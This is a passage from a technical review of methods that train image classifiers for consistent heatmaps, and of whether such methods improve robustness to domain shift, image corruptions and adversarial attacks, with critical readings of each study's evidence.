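The other three corruptions use the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). The amplitudes carry mostly texture, and the phases carry most of the shapes. One corruption scales down the phases, which adds artefacts that hide parts of the scene. Another sets every amplitude to the same value, which removes most colour and texture. The last removes the longest waves, leaving little more than edges.

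Training minimises the classification loss on both copies plus 0.06 times the sum of two map losses. The consistency loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two maps for the correct class, after a softmax over positions. The negative-class loss covers the three wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. If $p_c(i)$ is the share of class $c$'s map at position $i$, and the map has $N$ positions, the loss for one map is

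$$\sum_i \frac{1}{N} \log \frac{1/N}{p_c(i)}.$$

This is zero for a flat map and grows as the map concentrates on a few positions. For example, it is 0.90 for shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The loss is meant to discourage the network from finding a precise location for an absent object, but it doesn't directly reduce the wrong class's score. Maps of (0, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) both give zero loss, although the second gives the wrong class a score of 5.

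The first test used PACS, a collection of 9,991 pictures in seven classes. Cugu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on the 1,499 photographs in the PACS training set, and measured its accuracy on the other three kinds of picture.

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average | Standard deviation of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 55.6% | 18.6% | 25.8% | 33.3% | 2.4 |
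| AugMix | 63.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% | 40.8% | 1.4 |
| RandAugment (random standard operations) | 67.8% | 28.9% | 37.0% | 44.6% | 2.3 |
| The 22 corruptions alone | 67.2% | 30.3% | 43.8% | 47.1% | 1.7 |
| ACVC | 67.8% | 30.3% | 46.4% | 48.2% | 2.8 |

The corruptions alone added 13.8 points to the average, and the map losses added another 1.1. The gain from the map losses is smaller than the variation between runs of the same method, and most of it comes from sketches, where ACVC's standard deviation was 6.7 points. The choice of augmentation mattered far more than the map losses. Without the three Fourier corruptions, the other 19 alone averaged only 42.1%. One likely reason is that a photograph reduced to its edges looks somewhat like a sketch.

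Cugu and colleagues ran two larger tests. In the first, they trained the network on ten classes using 7,783 photographs from the COCO collection and tested it on six kinds of picture from another collection, DomainNet. In the second, they trained it on realistic images from all 345 DomainNet classes and tested it on the other five kinds of picture.

| Source of training images | No augmentation | Corruptions alone | ACVC |
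|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 52.4% ± 1.0 | 58.6% ± 0.7 | 60.0% ± 0.3 |
| DomainNet | 23.8% ± 0.8 | 26.7% ± 0.2 | 26.9% ± 0.0 |

The 1.4-point gain on COCO is the study's best evidence for the map losses because it is larger than the spread. On DomainNet, the gain is only 0.2 points, and accuracy on infographics falls from 13.6% to 12.9%.

ACVC adds two losses at once, so these comparisons can't show which of them helped. Cugu and colleagues therefore added each loss separately to training with corruptions, and also tried matching predictions as in AugMix.

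| Added to the corruptions | PACS | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% ± 1.7 | 58.6% ± 0.7 |
| Matching predictions | 47.4% ± 2.6 | 57.8% ± 0.6 |
| Matching maps, squared error | 42.9% ± 1.8 | 58.0% ± 0.4 |
| Matching maps, Jensen-Shannon divergence | 46.6% ± 2.7 | 59.7% ± 0.6 |
| Flat maps for wrong classes | 43.0% ± 0.9 | 59.7% ± 0.7 |
| Both map losses (ACVC) | 48.2% ± 2.8 | 60.0% ± 0.3 |

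On COCO, matching maps did better than matching predictions by 1.8 points, which supports the claim that maps provide a more useful training signal. But the negative-class loss, which doesn't compare the two copies, did just as well alone, and adding consistency to it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. On PACS, matching maps did slightly worse than either matching predictions or adding nothing. The two map losses each lowered accuracy there when used alone but raised it when used together. Results varied so much between runs that it is hard to tell whether this reflects a real interaction or chance.

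Cugu and colleagues also replaced the consistency target with the object's true outline, taken from COCO. Accuracy on the new domains was 58.7%, lower than with the negative-class loss alone. They suggest that the outline target spreads the map over the whole object and penalises sharp peaks, even those inside the object.

*Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) reports a larger improvement on PACS. It adds a penalty on what it calls attention drift to five existing training methods. All five improved in tests with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and three random seeds. Ordinary training gained 3.13 points, and two methods already designed to handle differences between groups of images gained 1.64 and 1.49 points. These gains are relative to the same methods without the penalty, so they don't show whether a penalty on unstable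 predictions would work as well.

### One repaired network per corruption

The largest reported gains in corruption robustness come from AR2, the repair method of Zhang and colleagues. It starts with a trained network and keeps a frozen copy as a reference. It then alternates between two stages:

1. **Map refinement.** Only the convolutional layers change. Training pulls the network's maps for both the clean image and the corrupted copy towards the frozen network's map for the clean image.
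2. **Fine-tuning.** The network trains on clean and corrupted images with the ordinary classification loss, to recover any accuracy lost in the first stage.

The loss for the first stage is

$$\sum_{c} \Big[ \text{MSE}\big(M_c(x), M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big) + \alpha \, \text{MSE}\big(M_c(x'), M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big) \Big],$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the corrupted copy, $M_c^{\text{ref}}$ the frozen network's map for class $c$, and MSE the mean squared error. The sum covers the top three classes for each of the two images on the CIFAR datasets and the top five on ImageNet. The constant $\alpha$ is 1 on CIFAR and 0.8 on ImageNet.

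Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-34 for the small images and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the mean corruption error. The error for a single corruption can exceed 100; it was 186 for the original network on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.2 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 82.0 | 69.2 | Not reported |
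| AugMix | 42.5 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepRepair (copies the style of noise onto clean images) | 40.5 | 61.3 | Not reported |
| AR2 | 30.4 | 48.7 | 54.0 |

The AugMix score on ImageNet-C is 4.3 points better than in the AugMix paper, but the baseline score is also better. AugMix lowers the error by about 12 points in both papers, so its benefit looks reproducible.

The scores for AR2 and AugMix are not directly comparable. AR2's score comes from 15 separate networks. Zhang and colleagues repaired each one with a single type of corruption at the middle severity, then tested it on that type at all five severities. AugMix is one network that saw none of the 15 types in training. To get AR2's results in practice, a user would have to know which corruption an image had and choose the matching network.

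AR2 did worse than AugMix on three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, even though it had trained on all three and AugMix had trained on no noise or blur. AR2's error was 64.2 against AugMix's 62.0 for Gaussian noise, 64.9 against 61.0 for shot noise (the grain of a dim photograph) and 71.5 against 63.4 for defocus blur.

The comparison with fine-tuning is more relevant to the role of maps, because it removes only the refinement stage. On CIFAR-10-C the difference is very large, 82.0 against 30.4, but the fine-tuned networks did surprisingly badly. Their error on Gaussian noise only fell from 186 to 166, while AugMix reached 68.5. This is surprising because networks usually learn to cope with the particular corruption they train on. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the usual failure as memorising those corruptions and not coping with new ones. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning also raised the clean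 error from 27.4% to 31.7%. Better training settings might therefore have closed much of the gap. There is no ImageNet-C result for fine-tuning alone, so we can't tell how much of the 22-point improvement came from the maps.

Zhang and colleagues also did not test matching predictions instead of maps. For a ResNet, the squared error between raw maps already penalizes differences in class scores, so the refinement stage trains the network to reproduce, from a corrupted image, the scores that the original network gave the clean image. Matching those scores directly might work just as well. They did try matching the clean and corrupted maps to each other, without the frozen reference, but this gave less robustness. This suggests that consistency alone is not enough and that a fixed, reliable target is an important part of the method.

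They tested each repaired network on the 14 corruptions it had not trained on, which gives 210 combinations for each dataset. On CIFAR-10-C, error rose in only seven combinations, by at most 6.8 points, and fell by more than 20 points in many others. Six of the seven came from the network repaired for contrast changes. So on small images the benefit often extended beyond the training corruption. Some of this is expected, because the 15 corruptions include three kinds of noise and several kinds of blur.

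The result on ImageNet-C was weaker. Error rose in 72 of the 210 combinations, though by only 0.84 points on average. Neither test included networks that had only been fine-tuned, so the improvements on other corruptions may come from training on damaged images in general.

Repair did little harm to accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, the 15 repaired networks had clean errors between 23.8% and 24.5%, compared with 23.9% before repair and 22.4% for AugMix. On CIFAR-10, the repaired networks averaged 6.5%, down from 8.6% before repair. The method needs a separate network for each corruption, which Zhang and colleagues call a limitation. They plan a version that handles several at once.

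### Composite images, crops and flips

Another research group designed two methods initially to improve heatmaps, and other researchers later tested the methods' robustness. Pillai and Pirsiavash (2021), in *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations*, wanted to stop networks from relying on an object's surroundings. If most training photographs of fish show someone holding the fish, a network may learn to recognise the hands.

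Their method, Grad-CAM consistency (GC), puts a training image in one cell of a two-by-two grid and fills the other cells with images of other classes. If the training image shows a keyboard, the grid's heatmap for "keyboard" should match the original image's heatmap in the keyboard's cell and be zero in the other three. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the grid's heatmap and this target, with each heatmap rescaled to sum to 1.

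In a ResNet, the composite's class score is roughly the average of the contributions from the four cells. Suppose the keyboard's cell has an average map value of 8 and each of the others has 1. The score is then (8 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.75, and 27% of it comes from pictures without a keyboard, a share that GC reduces towards zero.

On ImageNet, GC reduced the share of heat on the unrelated pictures from 21.5% to 7.4% for ResNet-50. Grad-CAM is exact at the last layer of a ResNet, apart from the cut-off, so this drop reflects a real change in where the positive part of the class score comes from. On ordinary images, the share of heat inside the box around the object rose from 54.8% to 59.4%. The map's highest point fell on or near the object in 80.3% of cases, about the same as the 80.0% before. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.4%.

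The results were a little better on MS-COCO, where each photograph can have several labels. With ResNet-18, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, rose from 67.6 to 68.6. Pillai and Pirsiavash did not test corrupted images or new domains.

Pillai and colleagues' CGC, the contrastive method that also pushes apart the maps of different images, uses random crops, flips and changes of scale instead of the composites. With ResNet-50, it placed heatmaps better but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points. The insertion score of its Grad-CAM maps rose from 0.486 to 0.522. Training took about 100 hours instead of 70.

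They also tested robustness on UnRel, a set of photographs of objects in unusual situations, such as a person riding a giraffe. A network that relies on the object itself should do better on these photographs than one that relies on familiar surroundings. On the 28 classes that UnRel shares with ImageNet, CGC raised the share of the map's heat inside the object's box from 51.7% to 74.2%, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points, from 40.7% to 38.3%. Accuracy fell less on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a better-placed map did not make the network more accurate in unfamiliar settings.

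CGC improved accuracy when classes were hard to tell apart or training images were scarce. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 85.7% for aircraft types and from 89.7% to 90.3% for car models. With only five training photographs per bird species, it rose from 51.7% to 55.2%, averaged over 20 random selections. These gains are consistent, but they were measured on ordinary test images, so they show that the loss can reduce overfitting but don't show that it protects against altered images.

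In another test, only 1% of the ImageNet training images had labels. CGC used the unlabeled images for its map loss, which needs no labels, and reached 55.2%, compared with 54.0% for a network that did not use them. The gain could come from the extra images rather than the maps, since a loss that matches predictions could also use them without labels.

### Matching the evidence instead of the heatmap

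In July 2026, Jiao and colleagues tested GC, CGC and their own method on corrupted images. Their method searches over image regions instead of using a heatmap, because heatmaps can match even when the evidence behind them differs.

At each step, the search reveals the region that most increases a score with three parts:

- **Consistency:** the network's output for its original answer when it sees only the selected regions.
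- **Collaboration:** one minus the output for that answer when the selected regions are hidden and the rest are visible.
- **Confidence:** how decisive the network's output is.

The search stops when the consistency part reaches 0.7. For a dog photograph, it might select the ear and then the muzzle. If training then flips the photograph, the flipped ear should be the best first choice and the flipped muzzle the best second choice. Let $q(r)$ be the score after adding region $r$, and $r^*$ the region that should come next. The ranking loss adds up, over all the other candidates,

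$$\max\big(0,\; q(r) - q(r^*) + \delta\big)$$

and then averages over all steps and candidates. The margin $\delta$ is the lead that the right region should have. With a margin of 0.1, if the ear scores 0.60 and two other regions score 0.45 and 0.65, the penalties are 0 and 0.15. A second loss applies at the last step. It penalises the network if the selected regions of the flipped image do not bring the output for the original answer up to 0.7 plus the margin.

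The search is slow, so Jiao and colleagues limited each step to four candidate regions and applied the loss only once every 20 training steps. They also skipped images that the network misclassified or classified with low confidence, and images where the search selected too large an area. With these limits, training took as long as it did with CGC and used less memory.

Their main tests used ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them through attention layers instead of sliding filters across it. They ran GC and CGC with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based heatmap made for transformers, in place of Grad-CAM, so the results concern heatmap consistency in general more than class activation maps. They trained the same starting network with each method for two passes over ImageNet.

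| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ObjectNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting network) | 81.44% | 40.86 | 36.13% | 35.43% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.15% | 42.03 | 36.55% | 29.29% |
| GC | 82.51% | 39.78 | 38.78% | 36.70% |
| CGC | 82.50% | 38.98 | 39.12% | 35.75% |
| Region search | 82.58% | 38.75 | 40.87% | 36.74% |

ObjectNet has photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and ImageNet-Sketch has drawings.

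CGC's result is some of the best evidence that matching heatmaps can improve corruption robustness. CGC lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 3 points relative to plain fine-tuning, and the crops and flips it uses have little in common with that benchmark's noise, blur and weather. But plain fine-tuning had made the network worse on corrupted images and much worse on sketches, and CGC's gain over the starting network is 1.9 points. Part of its advantage may therefore come from limiting the damage that fine-tuning does, which many other penalties might also do. The study didn't test a version that matches predictions, and didn't report the spread over repeated runs.

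The region search beats CGC by only 0.23 points on ImageNet-C. Jiao and colleagues trained their method with a learning rate of 0.00005 but used 0.0002 for GC and CGC. A lower learning rate keeps a network closer to its starting point, and the starting network did better than the plainly fine-tuned one on both corrupted images and sketches. The difference in learning rates could easily account for a 0.23-point gap. The lead on ObjectNet is larger, at 1.75 points, but the same objection applies.

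Matching explanations does not always help. Jiao and colleagues also tested a method by Li, Qiao and colleagues that matches heatmaps across different sources of images. The method raised the error on ImageNet-C to 49.68 and lowered ordinary accuracy to 78.77%.

In the earlier comparison, the ranking loss matched the order of the regions instead of only the final set. This brought a gain of 7.7 points on noisy images, but only 0.1 to 0.4 points on weather, blur and digital corruptions. An explanation based on more consistent evidence would have to account for this difference.

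For geometric changes, the results cover two convolutional networks.

| Test images | ResNet-50, baseline | ResNet-50, region search | ConvNeXt-B, baseline | ConvNeXt-B, region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.34% | 80.22% | 83.75% | 83.45% |
| Cropped | 72.58% | 72.61% | 78.07% | 77.94% |
| Rotated | 67.65% | 68.34% | 75.38% | 75.22% |
| Warped | 77.82% | 78.45% | 80.04% | 80.83% |
| Scaled | 75.82% | 76.67% | 78.89% | 79.71% |

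The rotations were 15, 30 and 45 degrees in each direction, and the scaling shrank images to between 50% and 80% of their size. ResNet-50 gained an average of 0.55 points on the altered images and lost 0.12 on clean ones. ConvNeXt-B gained an average of 0.33 points, but did slightly worse on crops and rotations and lost 0.30 on clean images. These gains are small compared with the losses the changes cause. ResNet-50 still lost about 12 points on rotated images. There are no results here for GC, CGC or the obvious alternative, ordinary training on rotated and rescaled images.

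In a separate experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, Jiao and colleagues tested whether the evidence itself had become more stable. They ran the region search on each image and its mirror image, compared the selected areas, and calculated insertion and deletion scores along the search. These are the results for ViT-B.

| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
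|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| GC | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| Region search | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

Stability stayed about the same under GC and CGC, although both train a network to give consistent heatmaps. The same was true of ViT-L, a larger transformer, where the baseline scored 0.15, GC 0.15 and CGC 0.13. If this also holds for the networks trained on all of ImageNet, CGC made those networks more robust to corruption without making their evidence more stable under flips, at least as measured by the search. That would be evidence against the usual explanation of why map consistency helps.

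The region search's improvement from 0.14 to 0.27 is also less clear than it looks, because much of it could come from smaller selections, without any closer match between them. The stability score is the shared area of the two selections divided by their combined area. If the combined area exceeds two thirds of the image, the score is also multiplied by the fraction of the image outside both selections. The score therefore depends heavily on how much of the image the search selects, which fell from 55% to 31% on average. Two unrelated selections that each cover 55% of an image would score about 0.08. At 31% each, they would score about 0.18, which is higher than the baseline's 0.14.

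The faithfulness scores, insertion and deletion, have a related weakness because they use the same search that supplied the training targets. The loss also directly rewards a network for giving its original answer when only a few regions are visible, so a network trained this way should do well on insertion even if its use of evidence in complete images has hardly changed. Training on partly hidden images with ordinary labels would be a useful control.

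Localisation improved most under the region search, the explanation method used in the network's training. Under this method, the share of images in which the selected area touched the object's box rose from 82.4% to 89.1%, and the average share of that area inside the box rose from 55.1% to 68.3%. Under Grad-ECLIP, the first measure fell from 86.6% to 86.4%, and the second rose only from 74.0% to 75.0%.

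The preprint is also unfinished. It still contains editorial notes, including a reminder to verify the name of a metric, and it cites a table for ViT-B results on geometric changes that the table does not contain. For what appears to be the same ViT-B network, the search selects an area of 31% in one table, 37% in another and 24% in a third. The small differences between methods need to be confirmed by a corrected version or an independent repetition.

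## Results against adversarial attacks

A method that helps with noise and fog may still fail against an attacker who alters images specifically to fool the network. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on such images. A defence based on heatmaps is worth using only if it works better than adversarial training.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training solves one problem inside another:

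$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \right].$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the classification loss $L$ for an image $x$ with label $y$, without altering any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered image. For the CIFAR datasets, researchers usually set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The search normally uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change beyond $\epsilon$, and repeats. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step.

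Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on attacked CIFAR-10 images. By the end of training, it correctly classified 44.9% of the test images under a 100-step PGD attack and 84.6% of clean ones. It had reached 52.7% under attack earlier in training, but adversarial training overfits, and accuracy under attack starts to fall well before training ends. A new method can therefore gain almost eight points over this baseline just by preventing the overfitting.

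Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on a network's robustness, because a better attack may succeed where that one failed. Some defences merely make the gradients useless to the attacker, a fault known as obfuscated gradients. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues give two warning signs of this fault: a one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack, or a larger $\epsilon$ does not help the attacker.

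### Keeping the map in place under attack

In *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2022) first studied how attacks change heatmaps. They took the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that Inception v3 classified correctly and attacked each in one step, which changed the network's answer for 74.1% of them. They compared the highest-valued cells of the 8 by 8 Grad-CAM maps before and after the attack. For the top five cells, the overlap (shared cells divided by combined cells) was 0.39 when the attack succeeded and 0.57 when it failed. For the top 20 cells, it was 0.61 and 0.77.

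Every image received the same kind of attack, so differences in the attack's severity cannot explain this result. But the map may still have shifted only because the attack damaged the features.

The maps also differed before the attack. They overlapped slightly less with the box around the object in the images where the attack later succeeded (0.65 against 0.70). Wu and colleagues therefore added two losses to adversarial training:

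- **Rectification** covers the highlighted part of the image and rewards the network if its output then changes a lot. The aim is for the highlighted region to contain all the evidence the network needs.
- **Preservation** penalizes the sum of the absolute differences between the Grad-CAM maps of the clean image and the attacked one.

Only the preservation loss penalizes inconsistent maps, so a gain from using both losses may not come from consistency. Wu and colleagues also combined their losses with adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that matches the class scores of the clean and attacked images. These are the results for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon$ at 8/255. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, directly targets the gap between class scores.

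| Training | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | C&W, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.4% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Adversarial, with map losses | 83.6% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| Adversarial, with matched class scores | 82.8% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial, with both | 80.5% | 52.0% | 42.3% |

Adding the map losses to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by about four points, but so did matching the class scores without any maps. Using both raised it by a further two to three points, though accuracy on clean images fell. The further gain suggests that the map losses do something that matching scores does not. The table doesn't show how much the results varied across repeated runs.

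On ImageNet, with $\epsilon$ at 16/255, the map losses raised ResNet-50's accuracy under 100-step PGD from zero to 1.3%. Accuracy under the C&W attack rose much more, from 0.3% to 18.1%, but an attacker can choose PGD, so the network's real robustness is at most 1.3%. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 55.4% to 46.5%.

The ImageNet network trained with both map losses and matched scores shows one of the warning signs. Its accuracy was 14.9% under the one-step attack but 29.2% under ten-step PGD, and fell to 12.6% only after 100 steps. The map losses probably didn't cause this, since the network trained with matched scores alone showed the same pattern. Singh and colleagues cite an evaluation of adversarial logit pairing as one of several studies in which a defence failed against attacks designed for it.

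Wu and colleagues designed an attack that tries to change both the map and the network's answer. Accuracy was 10.8% under this attack, compared with 13.6% under a three-step PGD attack. The attack would be a natural test for a defence that tries to keep the map consistent, but they give no results for it against their defended networks.

### Copying the map of an ordinary network

*Adversarial Robustness via Attention Transfer*, by Li, Feng and colleagues, reports a much larger gain. They use an ordinary network as a teacher. During adversarial training, they penalize the new network when its Grad-CAM maps for the clean and attacked images differ from the teacher's map for the clean image. They also penalize differences between the new network's class scores for the two images.

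On CIFAR-10, the method reached 63.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.9% for adversarial training, and 91.9% on clean images, compared with 87.3%. But the CIFAR-100 results suggest that much of the gain may depend on weak attacks. There, the method led adversarial training by 33.5 points under the one-step attack (62.7% to 29.2%) but by 4.6 points under 20-step PGD (28.7% to 24.1%).

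Li, Feng and colleagues show that the loss changes smoothly around two test images, as evidence against obfuscated gradients. They leave gradient-free attacks to future work. Their ablation study compares heatmaps for an example image rather than accuracies, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the maps and how much from matching the class scores.

### A bound that covers two classes

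Attacks by Subramanya and colleagues and by Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed a network's answer while leaving its heatmap mostly unchanged. Boopathy and colleagues pointed out that such attacks involve only one class's map. To change the answer from "monkey" to "fish", an attack must reverse the order of the two class scores. If each class's map adds up to its score, at least one of the two maps must also change.

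Let $A_c$ be the class activation map for class $c$, divided by the number of positions so that its values sum to the class score $S_c$, apart from the bias. The correct class is $y$, the attacker's class is $y'$, and $x'$ is the attacked version of image $x$. The proof starts from the single-class bound, which says that a score cannot change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in its map, $\lVert A_c(x) - A_c(x') \rVert_1$. For the attack to succeed, the rise in $S_{y'}$ and the fall in $S_y$ must add up to at least the original gap between them.

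Dividing by two gives

$$\frac{1}{2} \Big( \lVert A_y(x) - A_y(x') \rVert_1 + \lVert A_{y'}(x) - A_{y'}(x') \rVert_1 \Big) \ge \frac{1}{2} \big( S_y(x) - S_{y'}(x) \big).$$

If "monkey" scores 5 and "fish" scores 1, an attack that changes the prediction from monkey to fish must change the two maps by a total of at least 4. If it leaves the monkey map untouched, it must change the fish map by at least 4. The bound does not depend on $\epsilon$, so it also holds for stronger attacks.

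However, this result applies to raw maps. An attack can close the gap by leaving the monkey map unchanged and changing the fish map from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 0, 0), but both maps look the same as before once software rescales them. A person looking at ordinary heatmaps could therefore miss the attack.

The proof also uses only the sums of the maps, so a penalty that kept the two scores from changing would give the same guarantee. In practice, most of the change in the maps may be change in the scores. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the median was 4.36 for the left side and 3.54 for the bound, so little of the change could come from evidence moving around the grid without affecting the scores.

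### Training on the bound

Boopathy and colleagues built a training method on this result. A defender does not know which class an attacker will choose, so the method includes the maps of all the wrong classes, each weighted by the probability $P_c(x')$ that the network gives that class on the altered image:

$$\frac{1}{2} \lVert A_y(x) - A_y(x') \rVert_1 + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c \ne y} P_c(x') \, \lVert A_c(x) - A_c(x') \rVert_1.$$

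Training adds a penalty for changes in the maps to the classification loss on clean images. One version, Int, searches for the altered image that changes the maps most. Another, Int2, searches for the altered image that most increases the classification loss, as in adversarial training, but then penalises only the change in the maps. The tests ran 200-step PGD against a narrow Wide ResNet on 200 CIFAR-10 images. Training used an $\epsilon$ of up to 8/255.

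| Training | Clean images | $\epsilon$ = 4/255 | $\epsilon$ = 8/255 | $\epsilon$ = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Int, correct class's map only | 68.5% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Int | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| Int2 | 69.0% | 46.5% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Int2 with adversarial training | 68.0% | 48.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% |

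Int2 reached 29.0% without training on the labels of attacked images, so a map loss can make a network more robust. TRADES, an established defence that penalizes changes in the predicted probabilities, reached only 17.0%. As the theory predicts, most of the benefit disappeared when the loss covered only the correct class. Accuracy fell steadily as $\epsilon$ grew, and for Int it fell from 62.0% after one attack step to 27.5% after 100, so the results show neither of the two warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

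But the adversarial training baseline is weak. It scored 17.0% here, compared with about 45% in the experiments of Tack, Wu, Singh and their colleagues at the same $\epsilon$. This is probably partly because the network is small, with only 16 to 64 filters per layer. Boopathy and colleagues also raised $\epsilon$ gradually and reached 8/255 only at the end of training, which may have put adversarial training at a disadvantage against attacks of that size.

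The advantage disappeared on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. At a perturbation size of 8/255, adversarial training scored 28.5% and Int 21.5%. The version of Int that used only the correct class's map scored 26.5%, higher than the full version, which the theory does not predict. With 200 test images, each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the order is uncertain.

On handwritten digits, the map losses helped mainly against attacks larger than those used in training. At the training limit of 0.3, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, accuracy was 89.0% with adversarial training and 84.5% with Int2. At 0.35, accuracy fell to 1.0% with adversarial training but only to 55.5% with Int2. A fair comparison for these larger attacks would use adversarial training with a higher limit.

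A similar pattern appeared on a reduced version of ImageNet, where training used an $\epsilon$ of 0.003, less than one brightness step. Against attacks of size 2/255, Int scored 57.0% and adversarial training 45.5%. But Int was less accurate on clean images (66.0% against 79.0%), so part of its lead may reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

### Stable maps without matching gains in accuracy

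Other research aims for attributional robustness, meaning that both the heatmap and the answer stay the same under attack. In 2019 Chen and colleagues proposed robust attribution regularization (RAR), which penalises the change in integrated gradients between an image and its altered copy. In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) objected that RAR gives changes in minor and important pixels equal weight. Their method gives important pixels more weight. It also pushes the correct class's map to concentrate on a few pixels and the runner-up class's map to spread evenly.

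The table shows both kinds of robustness on four datasets. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy under a PGD attack, and the second is the share of the map's top pixels that stayed in the top group under an attack on the map.

| Images | Adversarial training | RAR | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.5% / 62.6% | 88.2% / 72.5% | 89.5% / 81.0% |
| Clothing | 73.0% / 46.1% | 70.3% / 72.1% | 71.6% / 81.5% |
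| Traffic signs | 83.2% / 68.9% | 77.1% / 74.0% | 82.3% / 77.2% |
| Flowers | 41.9% / 55.9% | 47.1% / 66.3% | 51.5% / 69.5% |

On every dataset, both methods made the maps more stable than adversarial training did. But adversarial training had the highest accuracy under attack on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, the flower dataset, RAR beat it by about five points. The percentages there are consistent with a test set of only 136 images, so that lead would amount to seven images.

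Results from a larger network on the same flower dataset show more clearly that two networks can have similarly stable maps but very different robustness. With the method of Singh and colleagues, 79.8% of the top pixels stayed in the top group, compared with 80.8% with adversarial training. Accuracy under attack was 33.1% with their method and 69.9% with adversarial training.

Boopathy and colleagues compared two versions of RAR, one that only stabilises the maps and one that also trains on the labels of attacked images (adversarial training). On handwritten digits with an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, the full version classified 88.0% of attacked images correctly and the maps-only version 0.5%, so nearly all the robustness came from training on the labels. But the maps-only version had not made the maps stable at that size of attack, perhaps partly because Boopathy and colleagues used an approximation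 of integrated gradients that takes less computation than the original method's. The result is therefore better evidence that RAR needs adversarial training than that stable maps are useless.

### Readable gradients

The gradient map of an ordinary network usually looks like noise, but that of an adversarially trained network often shows the outline of the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained why. They define a network's robustness at an image as the distance to the nearest image that gets a different answer. For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ for every image, and the distance is

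$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \lVert x \rVert \, |\cos \phi|,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. An image with pixel values (3, 4) has a length of 5. If the gradient is also (3, 4), the nearest change of answer is 5 away. If the gradient is (1, 0), the distance is 3, and if it is (4, −3), the image is already on the boundary. So the more closely the gradient resembles the image, the more robust the classifier is.

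For a deep network, Etmann and colleagues treated the function as a straight line near the image and compared the top class with its closest rival. Let $g$ be the gradient of the difference between their scores, and $\beta$ the part of that difference due to the network's biases. The estimated distance $\tilde\rho$ then satisfies

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \frac{|g \cdot x|}{\lVert g \rVert} + \frac{|\beta|}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

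If the bias term is small, a robust network must have a gradient that resembles the image. A gradient that resembles the image does not guarantee robustness, because the inequality only sets an upper limit on robustness. The linear approximation may also become inaccurate before the attack reaches the decision boundary.

The idea was tested on networks made robust by a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, not by adversarial training. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the median alignment between gradient and image rose steadily with the median distance to a successful attack. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. The connection is therefore not limited to adversarial training.

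Alignment is only a rough stand-in for readability, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on the colour encoding. Where black pixels have a value of zero, the gradient adds nothing to the product $g \cdot x$, even if the absence of a stroke there distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

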